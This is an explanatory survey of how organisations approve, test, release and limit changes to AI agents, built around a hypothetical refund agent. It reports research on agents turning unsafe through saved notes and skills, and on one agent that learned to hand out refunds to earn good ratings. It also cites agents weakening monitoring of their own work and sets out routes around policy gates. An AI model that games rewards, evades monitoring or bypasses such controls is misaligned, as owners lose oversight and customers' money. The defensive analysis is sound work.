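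The verdict "more permissive" also doesn't show how much more a new policy allows. Raising a limit to $101 gets the same verdict as raising it to $1 million. The solver's examples don't show how many real customers a change would affect, so trials on live traffic are needed to measure that.

### Who may approve

Whoever proposes an expansion usually wants it approved. A developer with a deadline has a reason to overlook problems in a new rule, and a language model that drafts policies may have been influenced by an attacker's email it just read. Progent reduces the model's exposure to such attacks by having it decide whether an update might be needed before it sees the result of the latest tool call. But the model must read that result to draft the update, so Progent has a separate approver decide on any expansion. The shop can likewise have the developer write the refund rule and the person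 responsible for refund losses approve it.

Some expansions need more scrutiny than others. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, defines eight types of critical policy change. The agent's owner must confirm a higher budget or a wider scope with a fingerprint or face scan. Clearing the list of approved addresses also needs a scan, presumably because an empty list means no restriction. Adding a single address or extending an expiry date needs only an ordinary confirmation. All of these changes need a signature from the owner's key to take effect. The scheme is easy to apply, but it grades changes by type, not size, so adding $1 to a budget requires the same scan as adding $10,000.

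An organisation can also set some permissions that ordinary approvals cannot change. Progent lets administrators write fixed rules that take precedence over the policy for a particular task. If the shop's owners use such a rule to forbid refunds above $500, the agent cannot exceed that amount even if a tired supervisor approves a $5,000 limit.

### The problem of approval fatigue

Approval depends on people paying attention, and there is good evidence that they often don't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about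 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, and the testers may have been less careful because their own code was not at risk. Even so, careful approvers would be unlikely to miss so many dangerous commands.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing code written by agents approved it more often as they gained experience, by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The code changes did not get smaller over that time, and approval of code written by humans fell. The reviewers may have learned that agents' code deserved more trust, so the rise does not prove they became careless. Either way, a high approval rate is a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, based on interviews, that repeated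 approvals can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and warns against treating them as consent to future permissions.

One option is to have people approve changes of policy instead of every action, which leaves them far fewer decisions to make. Anthropic found that its users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, against 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people look harder at larger and rarer decisions. But they may not be good at writing policies. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own permission policies blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than people who approved each action as it came, by 25 percentage points. That comparison comes from an initial sample with only 16 policy writers, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to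 40 points. The result is still a reason for caution about replacing many individual approvals with one policy decision.

What an approval request shows matters as well as how many requests there are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The solver's examples address this problem well when a policy changes, because a reviewer can judge "The agent may now refund $200 to an 800-day-old account" much more easily than an edited line of code.

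*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different rules for when an agent should ask for approval, and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The simulation can't settle which rule is best, because the ranking depended on assumptions about how quickly people tire. For policy changes, the solver can at least remove requests that grant nothing new, which requires no such assumption.

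### Signing and distribution

Once somebody has approved the refund rule, the approved text has to reach every gateway unaltered. *Bundles*, part of the documentation for the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, describes one way to do this. The operator packs the policy files into an archive along with a signed list of the files and their hashes. Each enforcement point downloads the archive and checks the signature with a public key that the operator installed there separately. It then checks that the files and their hashes match the list. If somebody changed the limit from $250 to $2,500 on the way, the hash would no longer match, and the engine would reject the archive, keep its existing policy and report the failure.

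Signing can also provide the barrier that Grok's prompts lacked, because a gateway can refuse any text without the approver's signature. Open Policy Agent loads an unsigned archive unless the operator has turned on verification. It currently supports only one signature per archive, so an organization that wants two people to approve each change must collect both approvals before anyone signs.

Gateways switch to a new policy at different times because each one checks for updates on its own schedule, every 10 to 20 seconds in the example configuration. For a short time, one gateway might allow a $200 refund while another refuses it.

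Keeping the old policy after a failed update is safe if the update would have given the agent more authority, but dangerous if it was meant to take authority away. If the shop discovers a fraud and cuts the refund limit to $20, a gateway that can't download or verify the new rule will go on paying refunds of up to $100, so an attacker might try to block the update. The engine also ignores the date of a signature, so someone who controlled the download server could send out an earlier, looser policy and it would pass every check. The shop should therefore confirm which version each gateway is running, and stop refunds through any gateway that falls behind.

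### Keeping the agent away from the gate

All of these checks depend on software and settings outside the policy. Anyone who can turn off signature checking, replace the public key or send the agent's calls around the gateway can defeat the gate without changing the refund rule. The comparison would correctly show that the old and new policies are equivalent. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the monitoring of their own work, so changes to the gate need an approval path that the agent cannot reach.

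A gate can ask a person before the agent changes anything that could affect its permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, lets coding agents edit files in a user's project folders without asking. It always asks before they edit anything else in the user's home directory, because a change to an agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. This is simple to set up, but it relies on the same person who approves everything else and may be tired.

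*aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a stronger barrier. It keeps the gateway, the policies, the users' keys and the secrets for outside services on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change any of them. An attacker who takes over the agent can still make any request that the policy allows, but cannot forge an approval or rewrite the rules. This protects only the calls that go through the gateway. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a separate proxy, because it then can't control tools built into the agent. If the refund agent has a built-in command line and a copy of the payment token, it can pay refunds without sending the request through a gateway.

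## How is a changed agent tested before and after release?

Owners have to run a changed agent to find out how it will behave, because comparing its old and new policies shows only what it is permitted to do. Test results from before the change are a poor guide, since even a modification unrelated to safety can make an agent less safe.

### How useful changes can make an agent less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary bug fixing and save notes on what worked. The agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests in a test set without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed the same.

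The team also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds of conversation, giving it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then started treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten queries is a small test, and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, is old. But the shop's agent could pick up the same habit, and its owners would see no warning in fifty rounds of good behaviour.

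In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in all seven models they tested. Saved experience from harmless tasks made each model more likely to carry out harmful requests. On BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. Longer prompts were not the cause. GPT-4o's rate was 51% in a version of the experiment where the agent kept updating its memory, but only 38% when the researchers replaced the saved experience with instructions of the same length.

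Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which an agent had gone from safe to unsafe. They attributed most of them to notes that described how to carry out a task but not when to decline it. Adding examples of refusals to the memory made the agent safer, but it completed fewer legitimate tasks.

Written instructions can have the same effect as an agent's own notes. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models skills, which are written procedures for legitimate tasks. Across three benchmarks, the models' success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and the share of harmful requests on which they took an unsafe action rose by the same amount. Skills written by experts raised that share by 12.7 points.

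In a case-by-case comparison, 50 of the 151 runs that were safe without skills became unsafe with them, while 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. The totals match the results for one model, Qwen3-30B. In 24 of the 50 runs that became unsafe, the agent took an unsafe action but did not achieve the harmful goal, so a test that checked only whether the agent achieved the goal would have missed them.

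All five models were small, and harmful requests are far more common in these benchmarks than among ordinary customers. Even so, the skills improved every model's performance on the harmless tasks in every benchmark, so testing only ordinary tasks would again have revealed no problem.

### The stages of a release

A changed agent should go through several tests, each closer to real use than the last. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires the owner to freeze the candidate version before testing, just as an approved policy must stay unchanged. The refund agent could go through the following stages.

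| Stage | What it can detect | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Checks without running the agent | A tool whose inputs have changed, or a permission that nobody proposed | Any unexplained difference from the approved manifest or policy |
| Sandbox, an isolated copy with invented customers and money | Mistakes on past cases and in staged attacks | A score below a level set in advance, or any failure on a must-pass case |
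| Shadow mode | Decisions on real requests that differ from the old version's | Too many differences that reviewers judge to be the new version's mistakes |
| Small share of live traffic | Effects of the agent's decisions, such as complaints and repeat claims | A refund that breaks a rule, or a jump in refunds compared with the old version |
| Full release | Rare faults, and faults that appear only under heavy use | The same limits as in the previous stage |
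| Continued monitoring | Later changes in customers, tools or the supplier's model | A lasting shift in behaviour, which leads to new tests or a rollback |

Sandbox tests can't fully predict live behaviour, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out. Past cases are an especially limited test for agents that hold conversations, because the records contain no customer replies to questions the old version never asked, such as whether they could send a photo of the damage.

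Shadow mode solves part of this problem by using today's requests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, because staff can judge the outputs before anyone acts on them. But the customer sees only the old version's reply, so the test can't show how a conversation would continue after the new version's reply. The shop must also disconnect the shadow copy from the real payment tool, or each customer could get two refunds.

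The next stage is a canary release, in which a small share of customers get the new version. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), this may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but shadow mode or a period in which people approve each action is preferable for one that modifies records. The refund agent modifies records, so the shop might begin by having staff approve every refund the new version proposes.

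A canary release also needs a stop condition and a person with authority to stop it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests three triggers for an automatic rollback: a spike in rule violations, an alert about leaked data, and an abnormal pattern of tool calls. The last is especially useful to the shop because nobody has to judge whether each decision was right. If the agent used to change the delivery address in 2% of conversations and now does so in 10%, something is probably wrong.

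The shop should compare the new version with the old one over the same days. Refund requests rise after Christmas, so even a good new version released in January would look bad beside December's figures. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little research on this problem for models, although canary releases are standard for other software. A comparison may also mislead if the change in conditions made the new version worse, for example because a supplier retrained the model on unusual recent data.

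Recommended sequences of tests and release steps differ in detail. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes one that places an independent review between the canary release and wider release. This gives the reviewer evidence from live use, but only after the agent has dealt with some customers.

If a trigger fires, the system should return to the old version without waiting for a meeting. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends rolling back the whole configuration, since an old model may not work with newer data or tools. The shop should also record the hashes of both versions, the number of customers who dealt with the new one, the reason for the rollback and any steps taken to make up for mistakes.

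### A full release process on a simulated robot arm

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built and measured a release process of this kind, although for a simulated robot arm and not a language-model agent. The arm can grasp, align and place objects, and each of these capabilities is a separate software module with its own versions. A new version must pass four compatibility checks:

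- **Interface:** whether the rest of the system can still call the new version and use its outputs.
- **Policy:** whether the existing rules cover everything it might do, including any new permissions it requests.
- **Behaviour:** whether its success, speed, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries stay close enough to the old version's.
- **Recovery:** whether the system could still notice a failure, stop safely and return to the old version.

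Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping module that squeezes 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. It picks up more objects, and every grasp stays within the force limit, so a policy that examines one action at a time permits them all. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped check. A refund agent could have a similar problem if its new version saved customer notes in a format that the old version couldn't read.

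After these checks, the candidate runs in a sandbox and then in shadow mode. If it passes, it takes control of the arm under monitoring, and the system restores the previous version if the new version's behaviour drifts. To test the process, the team made six good upgrades and eight faulty ones for each of three capabilities. The compatibility checks accepted all 18 good upgrades and stopped 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The other six had only slight faults and were left for the later stages to catch.

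The main experiment compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds. The team repeated it with 15 random seeds. Each seed sets the chance events in one run of the simulation. These are the averages for the final round. An activation counts as unsafe if the new version leads to unsafe behaviour once it is in control.

| | No upgrades | Direct upgrades | Gated upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
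| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The gate clearly prevented unsafe activations (p = 0.003), and none occurred in any round. The 60% figure for direct upgrades is less precise than it looks. Its standard deviation of 49 points matches nine runs at 100% and six at 0%, so the figure probably depends on which runs happened to receive a faulty upgrade in the last round.

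Gating upgrades for safety lost about three quarters of the gain in task success, although Qin and colleagues write that it keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Direct upgrades raised task success by 7.4 points over no upgrades, and gated upgrades raised it by only 1.9. Random variation could explain both the gap between direct and gated upgrades (p = 0.094) and the small gain from gated upgrades, so the gated system may have been no better at its tasks than one that never changed.

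In a separate test with looser and stricter safety settings, the process caught every faulty version but seems to have rejected between 54% and 64% of the good ones. The paper calls this figure a false accept rate, which can't be right if no faulty version got through. According to its text, the strictest setting rejected the most good versions.

Of the regressions that the sandbox or shadow mode detected, 40% appeared only in shadow mode. The sandbox missed every version that had started retrying its actions too often, because the problem occurred only with the timing of live inputs. This is good evidence for using both stages, but it doesn't show how many faults escaped both.

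The team also estimated the share of activations that would have been unsafe with one stage removed: 12.5% without the sandbox, 10.4% without monitoring and 6.2% without shadow mode. It calculated these figures from earlier results, but new runs without monitoring and without shadow mode came within two percentage points of the estimates.

The team tested rollback by adding sensor noise, changing the objects, delaying movements or doing all three at once while a version was already controlling the arm. The system returned to safe operation in 79.8% of cases according to the paper's abstract, or 79.6% according to its detailed results. About one rollback in five failed, so owners should rehearse a rollback before release rather than assume it will work.

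The order of the stages probably carries over to language-model agents, and the interface and policy checks should too, since an agent's tools have declared inputs and its policy lists its permissions. The percentages don't carry over, because Qin and colleagues planted the faults themselves, in categories that matched their four checks. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, got through because OpenAI had no test for it. The simulator can also detect whether the arm placed an object correctly, while a shop may never learn whether a customer deserved a refund.

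A refund agent also reads whatever customers write, including attempts to deceive it, and may respond differently to the same message. The simulator can restore its earlier state instantly, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge would be unrealistic even for a physical arm. They argue that the four checks would also suit a new version of a large model, but they have not tested this.

### How Uber changes its guardrail policies

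There is less evidence from live service. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses with its customer-facing agents. A small, fast language model reads each request before the agent receives it and each reply before the customer sees it, and blocks anything outside the agent's job. Each agent's policy lists allowed and blocked intents, such as booking a ride. The policy controls messages, not tool calls, but Uber has to change it as its agents gain abilities and attackers find new tricks.

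Engineers leave the live policy unchanged while they revise a clone and test it on three sets of examples: clear cases that serve as a minimum standard, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of live traffic. The clone must meet thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on all three sets. Engineers never validate a revision on the examples that prompted it or on near-duplicates of them, so a policy can't pass just because someone fitted it to the test.

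A person then reviews the candidate. If the reviewer approves it, it runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, then blocks real messages in a limited release, and then becomes the active policy. Uber uses the same frozen snapshot at every stage. If the candidate performs worse, the company stops the release and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

When the old and new policies disagree in shadow mode, either may be wrong, so Pal and colleagues don't count a disagreement as an error. A stronger model judges the message without seeing the filter's decision. Independent reviewers settle the cases where the model and the filter differ, and check a sample of those where they agree, which can reveal mistakes that both made.

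The benchmark results show why a candidate should have to pass several thresholds. Across four kinds of agent, the filter was 85.7% accurate with only a general description of the agent's job. A list of allowed intents, revised once, raised accuracy to 95.9% and cut wrongly approved messages from 25.0% to 4.7%. Adding a list of blocked intents cut wrong approvals further, to 2.0%, but raised wrongly blocked messages from 3.6% to 8.2%. A gate that tested only security would have accepted that addition despite the increase in wrongly blocked messages.

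Pal and colleagues divided the benchmark into three parts and tested each revision on a part that had not informed it, to check that they weren't overfitting. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. They report that in production the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. They don't report the thresholds, how many candidates failed at each stage or what problems they found in shadow mode. Their account shows that a large company can run such a process on live agents, but not how much each stage contributes.

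### Why small regressions are hard to see

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent may handle the same request differently each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that this undermines the usual software test, which expects the same input to give the same output. *AgentAssay* (2026) instead defines a regression as a fall in the success rate by more than a chosen margin. It also allows a third verdict besides pass and fail, for inconclusive evidence.

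Suppose that the old refund agent handles 90% of cases correctly and the new one 87%, a fall about the size of the one that Anthropic at first missed in Claude Code. With 100 test cases for each version, the worse version would score at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time. A standard formula gives the number of runs, n, that each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

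p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 runs for each version and 3,540 in total. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more runs.

| Success falls from 90% to | Runs needed for each version |
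|---|---|
| 80% | 200 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 87% | 1,770 |
| 89% | 14,700 |

*AgentAssay* estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 3,540 runs would cost about $18,000 to $53,000. A gate that tests only for a drop, rather than a change in either direction, needs fewer runs, about 1,400 for each version.

Testing both versions on the same cases can further reduce the number of cases needed, because some cases are hard for both. If 5% of cases pass on the old version but fail on the new one, and 2% do the reverse, about 600 shared cases are enough to detect the net decline. These should be 600 different cases, since running 60 cases ten times each shows little about how the agent handles other requests.

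*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) makes a similar calculation for whole benchmarks. Detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. But with the steadiest agent and benchmark in the study, eight passes would be enough to detect a one-point improvement.

Small regressions take a long time to find in live traffic. Suppose the shop receives 400 refund requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version. The shop would soon have a good estimate of the old version's success rate, but it would need about 1,030 cases from the new version to detect a fall to 87%, which would take more than seven weeks. It would detect a fall to 60% within about a day. A canary release therefore catches serious faults quickly, but the shop needs a large set of past cases to find small ones. All of this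 assumes that staff can tell which refunds were correct.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. If the new version redirects a parcel to a thief once in every 1,000 conversations, a trial of 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. The shop would need nearly 3,000 conversations without any cases to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. It makes more sense to test for such harms with staged attacks and to limit the damage one mistake can do.

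### Agents that change between releases

These tests assume that the candidate stays the same while the owners study it, but an agent that saves notes after each conversation changes slightly every day. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends treating each version that arises during a canary release as a new candidate, unless the owner has separately justified a method for learning in live use. The shop couldn't repeat thousands of runs for each new note, but it could test and release the agent's draft notes in batches.

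Testing could also include checking each note or skill as the agent saves it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to send a project's private settings to an outside address and save the method as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the settings out again. The second request contains nothing suspicious, so a test that examined only requests would pass it.

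Mao and colleagues gave agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then started a new session with only harmless ones. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tested saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into the new session. For one agent, the team added a check that removes unsafe steps when the agent saves a skill and ranks risky skills lower when the agent looks for one to use. The harm rate in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The check also removed some useful steps, but a gentler version lost at most 1.3 points of useful work and still cut harm by 16 points. The experiments used a single model, MiniMax-M2.7.

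Some protections don't depend on finding the bad note. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a guard that examined each tool call before it took effect. It reduced unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points across their three benchmarks, and the agents kept some of the improvement the skills had brought to harmless tasks. The guard also covers whatever the agent learns after its last test.

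## How much authority should a changed agent keep?

Tests can't cover everything an agent learns or loads after its release, so owners also need a rule for what a changed agent may do. By default it keeps all its authority, even after the shop replaces its model. Zhang and Zhang, who devised the six classes of change, propose deciding separately whether the old permission still applies to the changed agent and how much the agent may do under it.

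### A ceiling and a list of survivable changes

In their model, the owner gives the agent a grant, which fixes three things from the start:

- the ceiling B, the set of all effects that the agent can ever cause under this grant
- the initial active authority P₀, the effects that the agent may cause at first, all of which must be in B
- the transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives

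An effect is a result in the outside world, such as a $90 refund to a particular customer. A monitor, which for the shop would be its gateway, stores the grant and checks every action that has an effect.

Active authority can change as the work goes on. Whenever the system proposes a new version of it, the monitor cuts the proposal down to the ceiling:

P = P(proposed) ∩ B

A proposal can't give the agent more authority than the ceiling allows. If the ceiling allows refunds up to $100 and the proposal allows them up to $250, the agent gets $100. The monitor always accepts a proposal that only narrows the agent's authority. Any other proposal, including one that adds some permissions and removes others, must meet a condition written into the grant, such as a passed test. Only the owner can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant.

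The envelope works independently of the ceiling. The monitor labels each change by its kind, and if the envelope is missing the label of any change made since the grant began, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. If the shop switches to another company's model, for example, the agent has to stop because the shop never evaluated that model, even though every refund is still under $100.

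If a system gave an agent whatever authority its current task needs, an attacker could choose the agent's permissions by altering its plan, because the system would have to work out those needs from that plan. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that needs change even when the agent doesn't, as when it moves from drafting a refund to paying it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to an agent can extend its effects beyond the ceilings its owner has set, a property they call non-amplification. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor checks when the agent requests action a, and let Eff(S, a) be the effects that the action really has when the agent and its situation are in state S. Then, for every action the monitor admits:

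Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The first step relies on the assumption that the monitor's check covers everything the action will do. The second holds because the monitor admits an action only if its requested effects are within the active authority, and the third holds because the monitor has already cut that authority down to the ceiling. The argument doesn't depend on what has changed in the agent, so it applies after any number of changes.

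The proof is short because each assumption rules out a way for the refund agent to exceed its ceiling.

| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every protected effect goes through the monitor | The agent pays refunds from a built-in command line, using a copy of the payment token |
| The monitor's check covers all the effects of an action | A supplier alters the refund tool so that each refund also sends the customer's details to another company |
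| All active authority, including any passed to a sub-agent, stays under the owner's ceiling | A fraud-checking sub-agent receives the payment token with no limit and pays out $5,000 |
| The agent cannot alter the monitor | The agent changes the ceiling to $5,000, and the monitor faithfully applies the new figure |

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that may edit source files and run tests on its own machine. Its harness loads a new network tool without informing the monitor. When the agent runs the tests and sends their output to an outside server, the monitor applies its rules correctly to out-of-date information, treats the action as a local test, and allows it. The agent can repeat this any number of times, so the harm has no limit, and strengthening the other assumptions doesn't help.

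Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem, like a comparison of policies, doesn't show whether a permitted action is wise or whether several permitted actions are harmful together. The ceiling also can't express the shop's $2,000 daily limit, because a set of permitted effects has no running total. The model uses a separate budget for this, which in its detailed version counts actions instead of dollars. A budget of 20 payments, with a $100 ceiling on each, would cap the shop's loss at $2,000.

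Changes that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. An agent might be allowed to install a software package and to edit a settings file, and together these could open a connection to the internet. The monitor should therefore consider everything the agent could achieve by chaining its permitted actions. No program can calculate this exactly for an agent that runs arbitrary code, so the monitor has to overestimate, and it will sometimes suspend an agent that has done nothing dangerous. Zhang and Zhang call this the main problem their model leaves open.

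The model has not been tested empirically. One proposed test is to replay tasks while making controlled changes to an agent, then measure how often grants survive, how often agents exceed their original limits, how often harmless changes cause a suspension, and how often users have to approve again. Until someone runs this test, it's unclear whether the model would interrupt the shop once a year or several times a day.

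### Five changes to the refund agent

Suppose the shop's grant has a ceiling that covers reading orders, emailing customers and paying refunds up to $100, and an envelope that lists notes in memory and new versions of the same supplier's model.

| Change | Under the ceiling? | In the envelope? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit rises from $100 to $250 | No | The agent itself hasn't changed | Ask the owners for a new grant |
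| Agent gains a tool for changing delivery addresses | No | No | Suspend, then ask for a new grant |
| Supplier releases a new version of the model | Yes | Yes | Narrow until the new version passes its tests |
| Agent saves a note that a customer prefers email | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| Agent saves a note that late parcels always deserve a refund | Yes | Yes | Narrow until somebody has read the note |

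The new refund grant could raise the agent's limit gradually. The owners could set the ceiling at $250 and the active limit at $100, then let the active limit rise when the agent passes tests on larger refunds. They would only have to approve the grant once.

The address tool is different because the agent will read its description and may consider it when planning, even if the policy blocks every call. A more relaxed envelope could list adding a blocked tool as a survivable change, so that refunds continue in the meantime. The shop can also avoid an interruption by issuing the new grant before anyone installs the tool.

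*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies. The shop's test results for the old model are valid, because they are genuine and in date, but they don't apply to the new model. In Shajari's scheme, a claim such as "the agent judges refunds up to $100 correctly" needs evidence that is both valid and applicable. A policy then sets the agent's authority based on the supported claims, never above the owner's ceiling. When the model changes, the claim loses its support and the refund limit falls, perhaps to $25, without anyone editing the policy. The limit goes back up when the new model passes the tests.

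The same scheme can narrow the authority of an agent that hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets and then meets a severe disruption. For the shop, the equivalent might be a wave of organised fraud. Shajari has run the scheme only on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. That gives it slightly more practical support than Zhang and Zhang's model, but it has no record of live use.

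Neither work explains how to choose the ceiling. One that is too high offers little protection, and one that is too low makes the agent keep stopping for permission. The shop could start from the amount it can afford to lose if the agent is completely compromised, because that is when the ceiling matters.

### Simpler rules

Most systems use a simpler rule. Zhang and Zhang show that the common rules differ in which changes end an approval and in whether anything permanently limits the agent's authority.

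| Rule | What ends the approval | Weakness for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Full access for a session | The end of the session | A new model or a planted note inherits every permission |
| Confirmation of every action | Each action needs its own approval | Staff soon stop reading the requests |
| Exact match | Any change to a single byte | Every new note stops refunds |
| Matching tools only | A change to the agent's tools | A planted note or a weakened log goes unnoticed |
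| Earned autonomy | A serious incident, in most versions | Good behaviour may raise the limit without end |

Having people confirm every action would give the best protection if they paid attention, but most of Anthropic's paid testers didn't. Requiring an exact match is too strict, since it treats a corrected spelling mistake like a new payment tool. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), which deals mainly with authority shared among copies of an agent, points out that an exact match also rejects a safe successor that can do strictly less than the original.

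Checking only the tools is a sensible compromise, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the best argument for it. A language model receives both a tool's definition and a customer's message as text, but in the harness, tools determine which actions are possible, while messages affect which of them the agent chooses. Tools also change rarely, so requiring a new approval for each change is practical. Zhou's scheme does this with certificates tied to an agent's capabilities. But it is a weak defence when an agent already has dangerous tools, as the refund agent can do most of its possible damage with its current payment tool.

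### Can an agent earn more authority?

Many organisations would prefer to start an agent with little authority and extend it as the agent proves reliable. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes four levels named after human jobs. An Intern only reads and reports. A Junior recommends actions and carries out each one after a person approves it. A Senior acts within limits and tells people afterwards. A Principal runs its own area and passes only unusual cases to people.

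An agent must pass five gates to move up a level, covering performance, security, business value, its record of incidents, and approval by named people. The framework lists customer refunds "within limits" as work for a Senior agent. To reach that level, a refund agent would spend at least two weeks as an Intern and four as a Junior, with people accepting more than 95% of its recommendations. It would need eight more weeks without a critical incident to become a Principal, and a significant incident at that level would automatically demote it.

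AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* also recommends earned autonomy. At first, people should decide on actions with serious consequences, while the organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the record is good over a sustained period, the organisation can let the agent act and review its actions afterwards, and eventually give it full autonomy for that type of operation. AWS wants each type treated separately, so a good record on refunds wouldn't entitle the agent to change addresses. It argues against having people approve everything because overwhelmed reviewers would take the blame for mistakes they couldn't have caught.

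In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Cloud Security Alliance chief executive Reavis (2026) is more cautious about money. In the post's example, an agent may approve expenses up to $1,000 and must escalate anything larger. If the system detects something odd, the agent could drop automatically to a level where people approve every action. Reavis leaves open whether any AI should handle financial transactions with minimal supervision, and offers the whole scheme for discussion.

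Gradual promotion ties authority to evidence and limits early mistakes, but the agent may produce the evidence for its own promotion. Suppose the shop raises the refund limit whenever the agent goes a month with few complaints and good ratings. A fraudster could open several accounts, claim small refunds, leave excellent ratings and wait for the limit to rise. The agent could help without knowing it. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, a customer service agent learned to hand out refunds because they brought good ratings, and a promotion scheme based on ratings would have raised its limit.

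Zhang and Zhang therefore object only to letting performance raise the ceiling itself, not to an agent earning authority beneath a fixed ceiling. If an agent's own conduct can take it to the top level, the owner's only dependable protection against an attacker is the top level's limits, even while the agent is still at the bottom. If good behaviour could eventually raise the refund limit to $5,000, the shop should plan as though the limit were already $5,000.

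To get a tighter bound, the shop must make the most dangerous permissions depend on something the agent can't produce. Zhang and Zhang suggest a person's signature, a test the agent can't run on itself, outside attestation, or a date. For refunds, an employee could check a random sample against the delivery company's records each month, since the agent can influence its ratings but not those records.

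By this standard, the two industry schemes do fairly well. AWS expects some boundaries to stay permanently, however well an agent performs, because certain outcomes are unacceptable. The Cloud Security Alliance requires security tests and human approval at each promotion. But its Principal agents may negotiate their boundaries "within policy" and request temporary extra privileges, so the shop would still have to set an outer limit that agents could not negotiate.

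The performance gate is the weakest part of the framework. People using Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, so an agent with inattentive reviewers could easily pass a 95% threshold. Refund agents also read messages from strangers, some of whom will try to manipulate them, but the framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. A refund agent could therefore start paying customers unsupervised after a penetration test, which looks for ways to break into a system, without anyone testing whether customers can deceive it.

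The framework offers little evidence that promotion works. It describes one unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent became a Junior, and people then accepted more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. The agent still needed approval for every action, so the case can't show whether agents behave well without it. The Cloud Security Alliance's follow-up paper, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released for open review in June, fits the same four levels into a wider governance scheme.

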